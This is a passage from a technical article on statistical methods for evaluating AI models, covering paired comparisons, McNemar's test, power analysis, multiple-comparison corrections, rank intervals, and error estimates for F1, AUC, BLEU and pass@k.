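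They therefore also fitted a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate and allows many of those rates to be close to 0 or 1. They recommend choosing between the two models with a measure that estimates how well each would predict new data. Another check is to simulate results from the fitted model and see whether they resemble the real ones. For GAIA, a simulation that produced few all-or-nothing tasks would immediately show that the model fits poorly.

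Luettgau and colleagues also list checks on the computation, such as whether separate runs of the fitting algorithm reach the same answer. These checks are necessary, but the wrong statistical model can still pass them.

A mixed model also estimates the difficulty of every question, which may expose faulty ones and is useful even to someone who distrusts the model's intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for those models.

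The same approach can include sources of variation other than questions and answers. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) added random effects for scaffolds and for how well each language model suits each scaffold and task. They estimated how reliably benchmarks rank agents, on a scale where 1 means that chance plays no part. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying language models regardless of scaffold.

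Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because most of the benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. More tasks can't average out variation between scaffolds, just as more answers per question can't average out variation between questions. "Generalized accuracy" therefore generalizes only over what the test sampled, so if every question was run with one scaffold, the interval applies only to that scaffold.

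### Measuring answer variance from whole runs

Wang shows that you waste most of the data if you measure answer variance by running the whole benchmark several times and taking the standard deviation of the overall scores, which is a common method.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions five times, and every answer has a 50% chance of being right. Each answer has a variance of 0.25, so the variance of each run's overall score is 0.25/100, or 0.0025. This can be estimated either by computing the variance of the five overall scores, or by computing the variance of the five answers to each question, averaging it over the 100 questions, and dividing by 100.

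Both estimates are right on average, but the first has about 500 times the variance of the second. The first estimate uses only five numbers, so it is typically off by about 70% of the true value. The question-by-question estimate is typically off by about 3%, because it averages a hundred separate measurements. Coin flips are an especially favourable case. If every answer had an 80% chance of being right, the factor would be about 90, still a large improvement for no extra runs.

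The calculation must divide by K − 1, not K, when it computes the variance on each question. For right-or-wrong scores, the estimate for a question with observed accuracy p̂ᵢ is

K/(K − 1) × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)

and averaging over all the questions gives Â, the estimate of A. The estimate of question variance is then the variance of the question averages minus Â/K. In the example with 200 questions, the averages have a variance of 0.116, and subtracting 0.016 gives the correct 0.10.

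These corrections matter even in large tests, because adding questions does not remove an error present in every question. Wang compared models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that omitting the corrections produced errors of about 70% in the question variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The error was so large because question variance is small when the same problems are hard for both models.

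The question-by-question method assumes that chance affects each answer separately. If a faulty tool spoils an entire run, the scores in that run fall together, and only a comparison between whole runs will show it. Retraining a model with a different random seed also changes many answers at once. The overall scores from each run are therefore worth checking, even though they are a poor basis for an error bar.

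### The Terminal-Bench intervals

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of fewer than 100 hard tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. According to Wang, its creators based their confidence intervals on run-to-run variation alone. Wang calls this incorrect for a benchmark meant to measure an underlying ability, because the intervals leave out the question variance.

With the variances from the earlier example and five runs, an interval based only on answer variance is 2.7 times too narrow for generalized accuracy and would contain it about 53% of the time. More runs make this worse. With 50 runs, the score would look extremely precise, but the interval would be eight times too narrow and would contain the generalized accuracy only about 19% of the time.

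Once models solve a fair share of a small benchmark's tasks, the score depends on which tasks the designers included, and the ordinary statistical standards apply. Wang accepts, for extreme cases, the defence that the tasks are too hard to solve by luck. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one.

In other cases, only the exact questions matter. Wang's examples are a driving-theory test whose questions are public and a list of specific open problems that someone wants solved. A company whose agent will perform the same 80 tasks every night doesn't need to generalize to other tasks. Neither does an engineer who reruns a benchmark to check whether a published score can be reproduced, since a different result on identical tasks can't be due to the choice of tasks.

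Terminal-Bench's intervals, as Wang describes them, are reasonable for benchmark accuracy but much too narrow for a general claim about how well agents work in a terminal. Wang's objection is persuasive because leaderboard readers nearly always want the general claim. The tasks may not be a random sample of anything, which weakens any interval for generalized accuracy, but leaving out question variance assumes that the choice of tasks made no difference. Zhou and colleagues had the same difficulty because their programming problems were the most recent ones available, and they reported results for both benchmark and generalized accuracy. Benchmark creators who already have several runs could do the same without new runs.

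## When is one model better than another?

Suppose the spam filter's developers run a second filter, B, on the same 1,000 emails. The original, filter A, got 870 right, and B gets 850 right. The 95% intervals are 84.9% to 89.1% for A and 82.8% to 87.2% for B, so they overlap. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, it is common but usually wrong to conclude from such an overlap that nobody can tell which filter is better.

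In an extreme example from the notes, one model's loss is lower by 0.1 on every one of 1,000 test cases. That model is almost certainly better, even if each model's average loss has a standard error of 0.5 and so is only a rough estimate of its true loss.

### The standard error of a difference

If the two filters had been tested on separate random samples of email, their errors would be independent and the variances would add:

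SE² = SE_A² + SE_B²

The standard errors are 1.06 and 1.13 points, which gives 1.55 for the difference. The 95% interval for A's lead is therefore 2.0 ± 3.0 points, or −1.0 to 5.0.

Even when two models are tested on separate samples, checking whether their confidence intervals overlap is the wrong way to decide whether their scores differ significantly. Two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B) apart. The difference is statistically significant in the usual sense, meaning that its own 95% interval excludes zero, once the scores are 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²) apart. If the standard errors are equal, these thresholds are 3.9 and 2.8 standard errors, so the difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap by more than a quarter of their length.

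The filters actually saw the same emails, so their errors are not independent. The paired difference dᵢ is A's score on email i minus B's score on it. A's lead is the mean of these differences, so its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. Their variance is

Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

The covariance is positive if the same emails tend to be hard for both filters. A test set with unusually many hard emails then lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference.

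These are the filters' joint results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 820 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 100 |

The difference between the two models' scores is 1 on 50 emails, −1 on 30 and 0 on the other 920. The mean difference is 0.02, or 2 percentage points, and the mean square is 0.08, so the variance is 0.08 − 0.02² = 0.0796. The standard error of the mean difference is √(0.0796/1,000), or 0.89 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 3.7 points.

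The covariance accounts for the whole reduction in variance. Both filters are right on 82% of the emails. If they were independent, with the same accuracies, both would be right on 0.87 × 0.85 = 0.7395, or about 74%. The covariance is the difference, 0.82 − 0.7395 = 0.0805. Subtracting it twice from the unpaired variance of 0.2406 gives the paired variance, 0.0796.

Pairing requires no extra testing, only a record of each model's score on each example. Without that record, readers can still compute the paired standard error if a report gives the correlation r between the two models' scores:

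SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

For the filters, r is 0.67. Miller recommends publishing this correlation with each paired difference and its standard error. If the questions come in clusters, the clustered formula applies to the differences as it does to single scores.

Confidence intervals can change the conclusion we draw from a results table, as Miller shows with two invented models. The first leads by 2.5 points on MATH, and the second leads by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, so the second seems better on two of the three benchmarks. The paired intervals for these leads are 1.2 to 3.8 points on MATH, −1.0 to 7.2 on HumanEval and −0.7 to 6.1 on MGSM. Only the MATH interval excludes zero, so the first model's lead there is the only clear one.

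### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong scores, the evidence about which filter is better comes from the 80 emails on which they disagree. If the filters were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin flip. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, asks how surprising a split of 50 to 30 would be in 80 flips:

z = (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) = 2.24

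This split gives a p-value of 0.025, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the filters were equally accurate. Analysts usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

The exact version uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. The chance of 50 or more heads in 80 flips is 0.0165, and doubling it to allow for a lead in either direction gives 0.033. The "mid-p" version counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction.

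| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Unpaired comparison | 0.20 |
| McNemar, normal approximation | 0.025 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.033 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.026 |

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version of the McNemar test. They calculated how often each version would give a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should do so at most 5% of the time. The exact version averaged 2.0%, so it misses real differences unnecessarily. The normal approximation went over 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never above 5.4%. The mid-p version never went over 5% and was nearly as able to detect differences as the normal approximation, which makes it a good default.

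Software doesn't always follow this advice. *evalci* uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and otherwise uses a normal approximation with a continuity correction. Fagerland and colleagues found that this correction made the test about as conservative as the exact one.

McNemar's test does not measure the size of a lead. If one model is right on 50 emails that the other gets wrong, and wrong on 30 that the other gets right, the p-value is the same whether the test set has 1,000 emails or 100,000. But the lead is 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 0.02 in the larger. The confidence interval for the difference is therefore more useful than the p-value alone.

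For partial-credit scores, a paired permutation test serves a similar purpose. It randomly flips the signs of the paired differences thousands of times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) used this test on 100 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, with a p-value of 0.20 and a paired interval of −1.4 to 9.7.

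That result doesn't show that the two models are equally good, because the interval also includes a lead of nearly ten points. Even identical scores wouldn't show that. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that the top two entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard each solved 396 of 500 problems. Both solved the same 378, and each solved 18 that the other missed. The paired interval for the difference is about −2.4 to 2.4 points. To claim that two models are equivalent, an analyst has to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin.

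### Wang's all-pairs study

How much pairing helps depends on how strongly the models' scores are correlated. Wang measured this by computing the paired standard error for every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all, using millions of scored answers. Where the data included several answers per question, Wang also separated the question variance of each difference between two models' scores from its answer variance.

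Wang compared four methods on two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems. "Averaging" means averaging over enough answers to each problem to remove most of the answer variance.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
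| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work well together because they reduce different parts of the variance. Pairing removes the part of the question variance that the two models share. It doesn't cancel the answer variance, because the two models' chance deviations on the same question are independent. Averaging reduces the answer variance, but it leaves the question variance unchanged.

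In a second example, Wang evaluated two training runs that started from the same model on SWE-bench Verified as training went on. The unpaired analysis found no clear difference between them. The paired analysis gave a z-score of 1.7 (a p-value of about 0.09). Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, raised the z-score to 3.5 (a p-value of about 0.0005) without adding any problems. This evidence applies only to these two runs. Whether one training method is generally better also depends on how much repeated runs of each method vary.

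### A rule of thumb for published scores

On most benchmarks, Wang found that the paired standard error of a difference is close to one model's own standard error:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

A lead larger than the margin of one model's 95% interval is therefore probably significant. Readers can check this when a report gives only accuracies. For the filters, the rule gives a standard error of 1.06 points, and the actual figure is 0.89.

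Wang explains the pattern with a simple model. Across questions, a language model's chances of a right answer roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is its accuracy. The total variance p(1 − p) is then half question variance and half answer variance. If two models match in their chance of success on each question, the question variance cancels in their difference. This leaves the two answer variances, which add up to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's score.

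The study covers only right-or-wrong scores and doesn't account for clusters of related questions. Wang also notes that the rule underestimates the standard error when models do little better than guessing on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, because their scores then behave more like independent ones. The rule overestimates the standard error for some closely related systems, such as two SWE-bench entries that differ mainly by a fixed filter on their answers.

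Averaging has a drawback too, because it can detect real differences that may not matter. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly, and another has a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, the one-point difference is certain to become significant. But if each model answered each question many times and gave its most common answer, both would get nearly everything right.

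### How many questions does a comparison need?

The power of a test is the probability that it will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Suppose model A's true lead is δ, and V is the variance of the paired difference on one question, so the standard error is √(V/n). The observed lead is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. It varies around δ in a roughly normal distribution, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the threshold:

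δ − 0.84 × √(V/n) = 1.96 × √(V/n)

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ² ≈ 7.85 × V / δ²

Detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many questions. If each model answers every question K times, V is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' expected scores, plus 1/K times the sum of the two models' answer variances.

Miller gives an example with V = 1/9 and a lead of 3 points. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. However, the example's assumptions give a V of 1/12, not 1/9, which would require only 727 questions. Miller assumes that both models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with no answer variance and a correlation of 0.5. Each model's variance is then 1/12, so V is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. A correlation of one third would give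 1/9 and 969 questions. The advice to have about 1,000 questions is still sensible, since nobody knows the correlation exactly beforehand.

Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true lead that a test of fixed size has 80% power to detect. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to under 8.

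For right-or-wrong scores, V is the disagreement rate (the share of questions that exactly one model gets right) minus δ². The filters disagree on 8% of emails. If that rate stays the same, these are the approximate numbers of emails needed for 80% power:

| True lead | Same emails for both filters | Separate emails, per filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 240 | 750 |
| 2 points | 1,600 | 4,700 |
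| 1 point | 6,300 | 19,000 |

A test on 1,000 shared emails would detect a true lead of 2 points only about 61% of the time, so the developers were a little lucky to get a significant result.

Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, suggest that researchers commit to a disagreement rate and a minimum detectable effect before running a test. Their example is quantization, which stores a language model's parameters in fewer bits so that it can run on cheaper hardware, and which studies often report "preserves" accuracy. They tested four models on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, and accuracy never changed by more than 3.2 points. But if the original and compressed versions disagree on 10% of questions, a 500-question test has 80% power only for changes of 4.0 points or more. If they disagree on 5%, the minimum is 2.8 points. Zhuang, Li and Fan hadn't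 kept the per-question results, so they couldn't tell which disagreement rate applied.

### Many tests are too small

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that language researchers often ran tests too small for the improvements they claimed. They estimated the minimum detectable effect against the best model of the time for several test sets, mostly from the GLUE collection of language-understanding tasks:

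| Test set | Examples | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

By their estimate, only 46% of the past comparisons they collected had adequate power. Most papers had reported no significance test at all.

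A small test set also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. Suppose filter A's true lead were 1 point and the standard error were still 0.89. The observed lead would have to reach 1.75 points to be significant, which would happen about 20% of the time. Every significant result in A's favour would overstate the lead by at least 75%. If researchers publish only significant results, the published improvements will be too large on average.

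Practice had improved little by 2024. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 16% of benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which is the figure Arawjo cites.

Differences between models are harder to detect in safety tests because harmful answers are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 15% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% with the usual two-sided test would take about 4,670 prompts per model. This calculation treats the models' results as independent, so pairing them by prompt would reduce the number needed if the same prompts tended to produce harmful answers from both models.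 A suite too small for this comparison can still put a useful upper limit on one model's rate of harmful answers.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators use power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of test items. When more items aren't available, evaluators can combine evidence from several benchmarks. Wang suggests adding up the z-scores for the difference between two models on k benchmarks and dividing the sum by √k. A single z-score of 1.3 is weak evidence of a difference, but four of them combine to give 2.6. This method works only if the benchmarks are independent and the analyst chose them before seeing the results.

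### Comparing many models at once

A leaderboard of ten models allows 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten were equally good and each pair were tested at the 5% level, about two pairs on average would appear significantly different by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, a p-value has to be below 0.05/45, or about 0.0011, to count as significant. The chance of one or more false alarms is then at most 5%.

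Holm's correction gives the same guarantee but detects more differences. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that fails by exceeding its threshold. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the two models are equally good in k of the m pairs. A false alarm requires at least one of those k pairs to pass. When the first of them is tested, at most m − k pairs have already passed, so its threshold is no higher than 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k pairs has a p-value that low is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

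*evalci* compared nine models on their published MMLU accuracies, applying Holm's correction across all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant, though each would have been if tested alone. The ordinary unpaired formula gives them p-values between 0.017 and 0.029. After the other 33 pairs have passed, the next threshold is 0.05/3, or 0.0167, and the smallest of these p-values is slightly above it. A paired test might well have separated these models, but it needs per-question results, which weren't public.

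The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can change which models share first place. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that operate computers, compared ten models using exact McNemar tests with the Bonferroni correction. Of the 45 pairs, 21 differed significantly, and seven models formed a "leading group" that did not differ significantly from the top one, Claude Opus 5. The group included GPT-5.6 Terra, whose p-value against Claude Opus 5 was 0.00152. Under Holm's correction, the threshold after 21 significant results would be 0.05/24, or 0.0021, so Terra would drop out of the group.

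A correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison that could have produced the reported result. Developers who decide in advance to compare one new model with one old model need no correction. If they try twenty new models and report only the one that beats the old model, the correction should cover all twenty comparisons.

### Uncertainty about ranks

Leaderboard ranks make small gaps in score look like an established order. Liu and colleagues examined the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified as of July 2026. Neighbouring entries typically differed by one solved problem out of 500, while about 61 problems were solved by only one of the two. Exact McNemar tests found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. The smallest p-value was 0.545, so a less conservative version of the test wouldn't have found one either. With that much disagreement,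 the paired formula shows that detecting a one-in-500 gap with 80% power would require about 240,000 problems.

Larger gaps on the leaderboard can still be statistically significant. Among all 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly before Holm's correction for multiple comparisons and 41 did after it. On a larger SWE-bench test, with 2,294 problems and a much wider range of scores, the same method found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

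Error bars on individual scores can't fully show how precisely we know the difference between two models. Wang points out that the difference between two similar models may be very precise, while their differences from a third model are much noisier. A single error bar per model therefore can't be the right length for both comparisons.

An interval for each model's rank is more informative than the rank alone. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds one from the confidence intervals for pairwise differences. If the interval for a pair excludes zero, one model is counted as better than the other. Otherwise their order is undecided. Suppose that, among ten models, two are counted as better than model C, three as worse and four as undecided. The interval for C's rank is then 3 to 7.

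The pairwise intervals must be wide enough that, in 95% of repeated samples, all of them contain the true differences at once. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this is sufficient because, whenever they all do, every settled order is correct and every rank interval contains the true rank.

For one model chosen in advance, nine comparisons are enough, and the interval is usually narrower. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) warns that this interval may not be valid for a model picked after looking at the ranking. Readers nearly always want to know about the top model, so leaderboards need intervals that cover all models together.

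Another option is to sort models into tiers. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, go down the ranking and start a new tier when a model is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. False splits are more likely because the leader has the highest score in its tier partly through luck. When they simulated ten equally good agents, applying Holm's correction only to the comparisons made on the way down produced a false split 11% to 24% of the time.

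One method for comparing many agents is to shuffle their names within each task many times and record, for each shuffle, the largest difference between any two agents, measured in standard errors. Two agents count as different only if the difference between their actual scores, also in standard errors, is larger than nearly all of these maximums. This reduced false splits between tiers to between 3% and 6%. In September 2026, the method put the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified in a single tier, with scores spanning 3.6 points. None of the 45 pairs differed significantly, so each agent's rank could be anything from 1 to 10.

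Models in the same tier can still differ significantly from each other. In the *CLASHarness* results, a model belonged to the leading group if the test couldn't separate it from the leader, yet GPT-5.6 Sol differed significantly from two other members of that group. The number of tiers also depends on whether the analysis corrects for multiple comparisons. Liu and colleagues got three tiers without a correction and two with Holm's.

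More tasks would separate more models, but agent tasks are expensive to write. Dong and colleagues show that more detailed scoring can sometimes help instead. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the official contest scores split the top ten models into three tiers. When the same results were scored only on whether each model matched the median human contestant, all ten fell into one tier, because the leading models nearly always passed. But on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail results gave four tiers and the researchers' graded score gave three, because a few extreme values made the graded score noisier.

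## What about metrics that are not simple averages?

Accuracy is an average: each email earns a 1 or a 0, whatever happens to the other emails. Many common metrics have no such list of per-example scores, so an analyst can't take a standard deviation and divide it by √n. The results of spam filter A on its 1,000 test emails show the problem:

| | Flagged as spam | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 280 true positives (TP) | 120 false negatives (FN) |
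| Genuine | 10 false positives (FP) | 590 true negatives (TN) |

Precision, the share of flagged emails that really are spam, is 280/290, or 96.6%. This is nearly an ordinary proportion, so the basic formula works with n as the 290 flagged emails and gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the filter determines which emails are in the denominator. A second filter would flag a different set, so an analyst can't subtract one filter's precision from the other's email by email, as with accuracy.

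A classifier's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision and its recall (the 70% of spam that it catches). In terms of the table,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 560/690 = 81.2%

F1 is a fraction, and catching one more spam message changes both its numerator and its denominator. How much that catch adds to F1 therefore depends on the results for all the other emails.

### The delta method, worked on F1

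A smooth curve looks almost straight if you zoom in far enough. The delta method replaces the metric with a straight line near the observed result, because the standard error of a straight-line function is easy to compute. For a metric g that depends on one estimate x̂, the rule is

SE(g(x̂)) ≈ |slope of g at x̂| × SE(x̂)

F1 depends on two shares of the test set. Let a be the share of true positives, 0.28, and b the share of errors of either kind, 0.13. Then F1 = 2a/(2a + b), and its slopes are

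- for a: 2b/(2a + b)² = 0.26/0.4761 = 0.546
- for b: −2a/(2a + b)² = −0.56/0.4761 = −1.176

So for small changes, F1 behaves like an average in which every true positive scores 0.546, every error scores −1.176 and every true negative scores 0. On this test set those scores average zero, so their variance is just their average square:

0.28 × 0.546² + 0.13 × 1.176² = 0.263

The standard error is √(0.263/1,000) = 0.0162, or 1.6 points, and the 95% interval is 78.0% to 84.3%. Putting 81.2% into the formula for accuracy, with n = 1,000, would give 1.2 points, about a quarter too small.

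The algebra simplifies to

SE = √(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN))

The F1 score doesn't count true negatives. If the developers added 10,000 obviously genuine emails and the filter passed them all, its accuracy would rise to 98.8% with a tiny standard error, but its F1 score and that score's standard error wouldn't change.

The delta method still relies on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues rate its coverage as inadequate for small tests. The method also gives a standard error of zero after a perfect score. An easy workaround for F1 starts with J, the share of true positives among all emails except the true negatives, here 280/410. J is an ordinary proportion and F1 equals 2J/(1 + J), so an analyst can compute the Wilson interval for J and convert both ends to F1. For the filter this gives 77.8% to 84.1%, almost the same as before. If a test had only eight spam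 messages and the filter caught all of them with no false alarms, the delta method would give 100% to 100%, while the converted Wilson interval would be 80.6% to 100%.

That trick doesn't extend to every metric from the same four counts, but the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues tested on F1 does.

### AUC and the rarer class

Many classifiers give each case a score, such as an estimated probability that an email is spam, and developers choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of spam caught against the share of genuine email wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting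 as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 50%.

An analyst estimates the AUC by comparing the score of every positive with the score of every negative. With 400 spam messages and 600 genuine ones, that is 240,000 comparisons. They are far from independent, because each spam message appears in 600 of them, and one badly scored message can make hundreds of them come out wrong.

In 1988, Elizabeth DeLong, David DeLong and Daniel Clarke-Pearson published the variance estimate that most software now uses. It goes back from pairs to cases. Each positive gets a value V, the share of negatives that it outranks. Each negative gets a value W, the share of positives that outrank it. Both sets of values average to the AUC, and with m positives and n negatives,

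Var(AUC) ≈ (variance of V)/m + (variance of W)/n

Suppose three spam messages get scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four genuine ones get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The values of V are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the values of W are 0.67, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets average 0.917. The variance of V is 0.0208 and that of W is 0.0278, so the variance of the AUC is 0.0208/3 + 0.0278/4 = 0.0139. Its standard error is therefore 0.118, or about 12 points.

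Each class contributes its own term, and extra cases in one class do nothing for the other's. The table assumes that V and W both have a variance of 0.02, which is realistic for an AUC near 90%:

| Positives | Negatives | Pairs | Standard error of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 900 | 90,000 | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 980 | 19,600 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 99,980 | 1,999,600 | 3.2 points |

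If a hospital tests a model on 100,000 scans and 20 of them show the disease, the result is only as precise as that of a study with 20 patients. In the first row, treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.06 points, about 15 times too small.

To compare two models on the same cases, the analyst subtracts one model's V from the other's for each positive, does the same with W for each negative, and applies the formula to the differences. This keeps the benefit of pairing. If a model ranks every positive above every negative, all its V and W values are 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, so small tests with perfect separation need another method.

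### Scores for a whole corpus

BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, counts how many of the single words and two-, three- and four-word phrases in the machine's output also appear in a human reference translation. For each length, it adds up the matches over the whole test set and divides by the total number of words or phrases of that length in the output. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and applies a penalty if the output is too short overall.

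A score computed from totals over the whole test set can differ from the average of per-sentence scores. If 1 of 5 words matches in one sentence and 36 of 45 match in another, the corpus has 37 matches in 50 words, or 74%, but the average of the two sentences' shares is 50%. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026), a paper on software for testing language models at scale, recommends a paired t-test for comparing BLEU scores. That test suits BLEU scores computed for each sentence and then averaged. It doesn't suit corpus-level BLEU, which combines the counts from all sentences into one score and so gives no per-sentence differences to test.

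The delta method could handle BLEU, with slopes for every count and for the length penalty, but almost nobody uses it for this because the bootstrap works without slopes.

### The bootstrap

Ideally the analyst would draw many new test sets from the population and watch the metric vary. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, draws them from the test set itself:

1. Draw n examples at random from the n in the test set, with replacement. Some appear twice or more, and on average about 37% don't appear at all.
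2. Recompute the whole metric on this resample.
3. Repeat both steps B times.
4. Use the standard deviation of the B results as the standard error.

For BLEU, the analyst stores each sentence's counts and lengths, then repeatedly resamples the sentences and adds up their stored values, so the model doesn't have to translate anything twice. To compare two models, the analyst uses the same resampled sentences for both and records the difference in BLEU each time.

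The analyst should resample whatever units the test set's designers drew independently, so sentences from the same article have to stay together as a cluster. If the designers fixed the numbers of spam and genuine emails in advance, the analyst should resample the two groups separately and keep those numbers fixed.

The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the B results. It can be off-center when the metric is biased or skewed. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval keeps the same resamples but reads off different percentiles. The lower one is

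Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − A₀(z₀ − 1.96)))

and the upper one has +1.96 in place of −1.96. Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. The bias correction z₀ comes from the share of resamples that fall below the original estimate. The acceleration A₀ allows for a standard error that changes with the true value of the metric, and the analyst estimates it by leaving out each example in turn.

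If 54% of the resamples are below the original estimate and A₀ is zero, then z₀ is 0.10 and the interval runs from the 3.9th to the 98.5th percentile. The interval moves up because the metric tends to come out too low. If z₀ and A₀ are both zero, BCa gives the ordinary percentile interval. According to Mitra, BCa intervals have better coverage, especially for skewed distributions, so they are a sensible choice for F1 or BLEU when the software offers them.

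Mitra describes using 1,000 resamples, and Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000. A thousand is plenty for a standard error, which will be off by about 2%, but the ends of an interval are noisier. With 1,000 resamples, the lower limit of a 95% interval depends on the 25 lowest results, and it could easily fall anywhere from the 1.5th to the 3.5th percentile instead of at the 2.5th. With 10,000, the range is about 2.2 to 2.8. The computation is quick, so there is little reason to stop at 1,000 for a published interval. However, more resamples only reduce this computational noise and add no information about the population.

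### Where the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap treats the test set as a stand-in for the population, which works poorly when the test set is small. After a perfect score, every resample gives the same score, so the interval has zero width, and BCa doesn't fix this. Rare classes cause problems even in large test sets. If only 3 of 1,000 cases are positive, about 5% of resamples contain no positives, and their AUC is undefined.

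The bootstrap also fails for metrics that depend on extreme values. Suppose a safety team reports the largest loss in 1,000 test cases. About 63% of resamples contain that same case, so most of the bootstrap distribution is at the observed maximum. No resample can contain a larger loss, even though the population may contain much larger ones.

If the analyst resamples single questions from a clustered test, the intervals are too narrow, and a million resamples won't widen them.

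For a plain mean, the bootstrap adds almost nothing. With unlimited resamples, its variance for the mean is exactly

Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / n²

That is the basic formula with n in place of n − 1, so the bootstrap standard error for the filter's accuracy is 1.06 points, give or take a little random noise. Bootstrapping the accuracy is no more careful than dividing by √n, because it gives the same estimate under the same assumptions.

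### At least one success in k attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. It is common in programming tests, where a computer can check several candidate solutions and keep one that works. With the right estimator, pass@k is a simple average.

The 2021 OpenAI paper that introduced the HumanEval benchmark gives the estimator. The model makes K attempts at each question, with K at least as large as k, and c of them succeed. If someone picked k of the K attempts at random, the chance that at least one is a success would be

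1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k)

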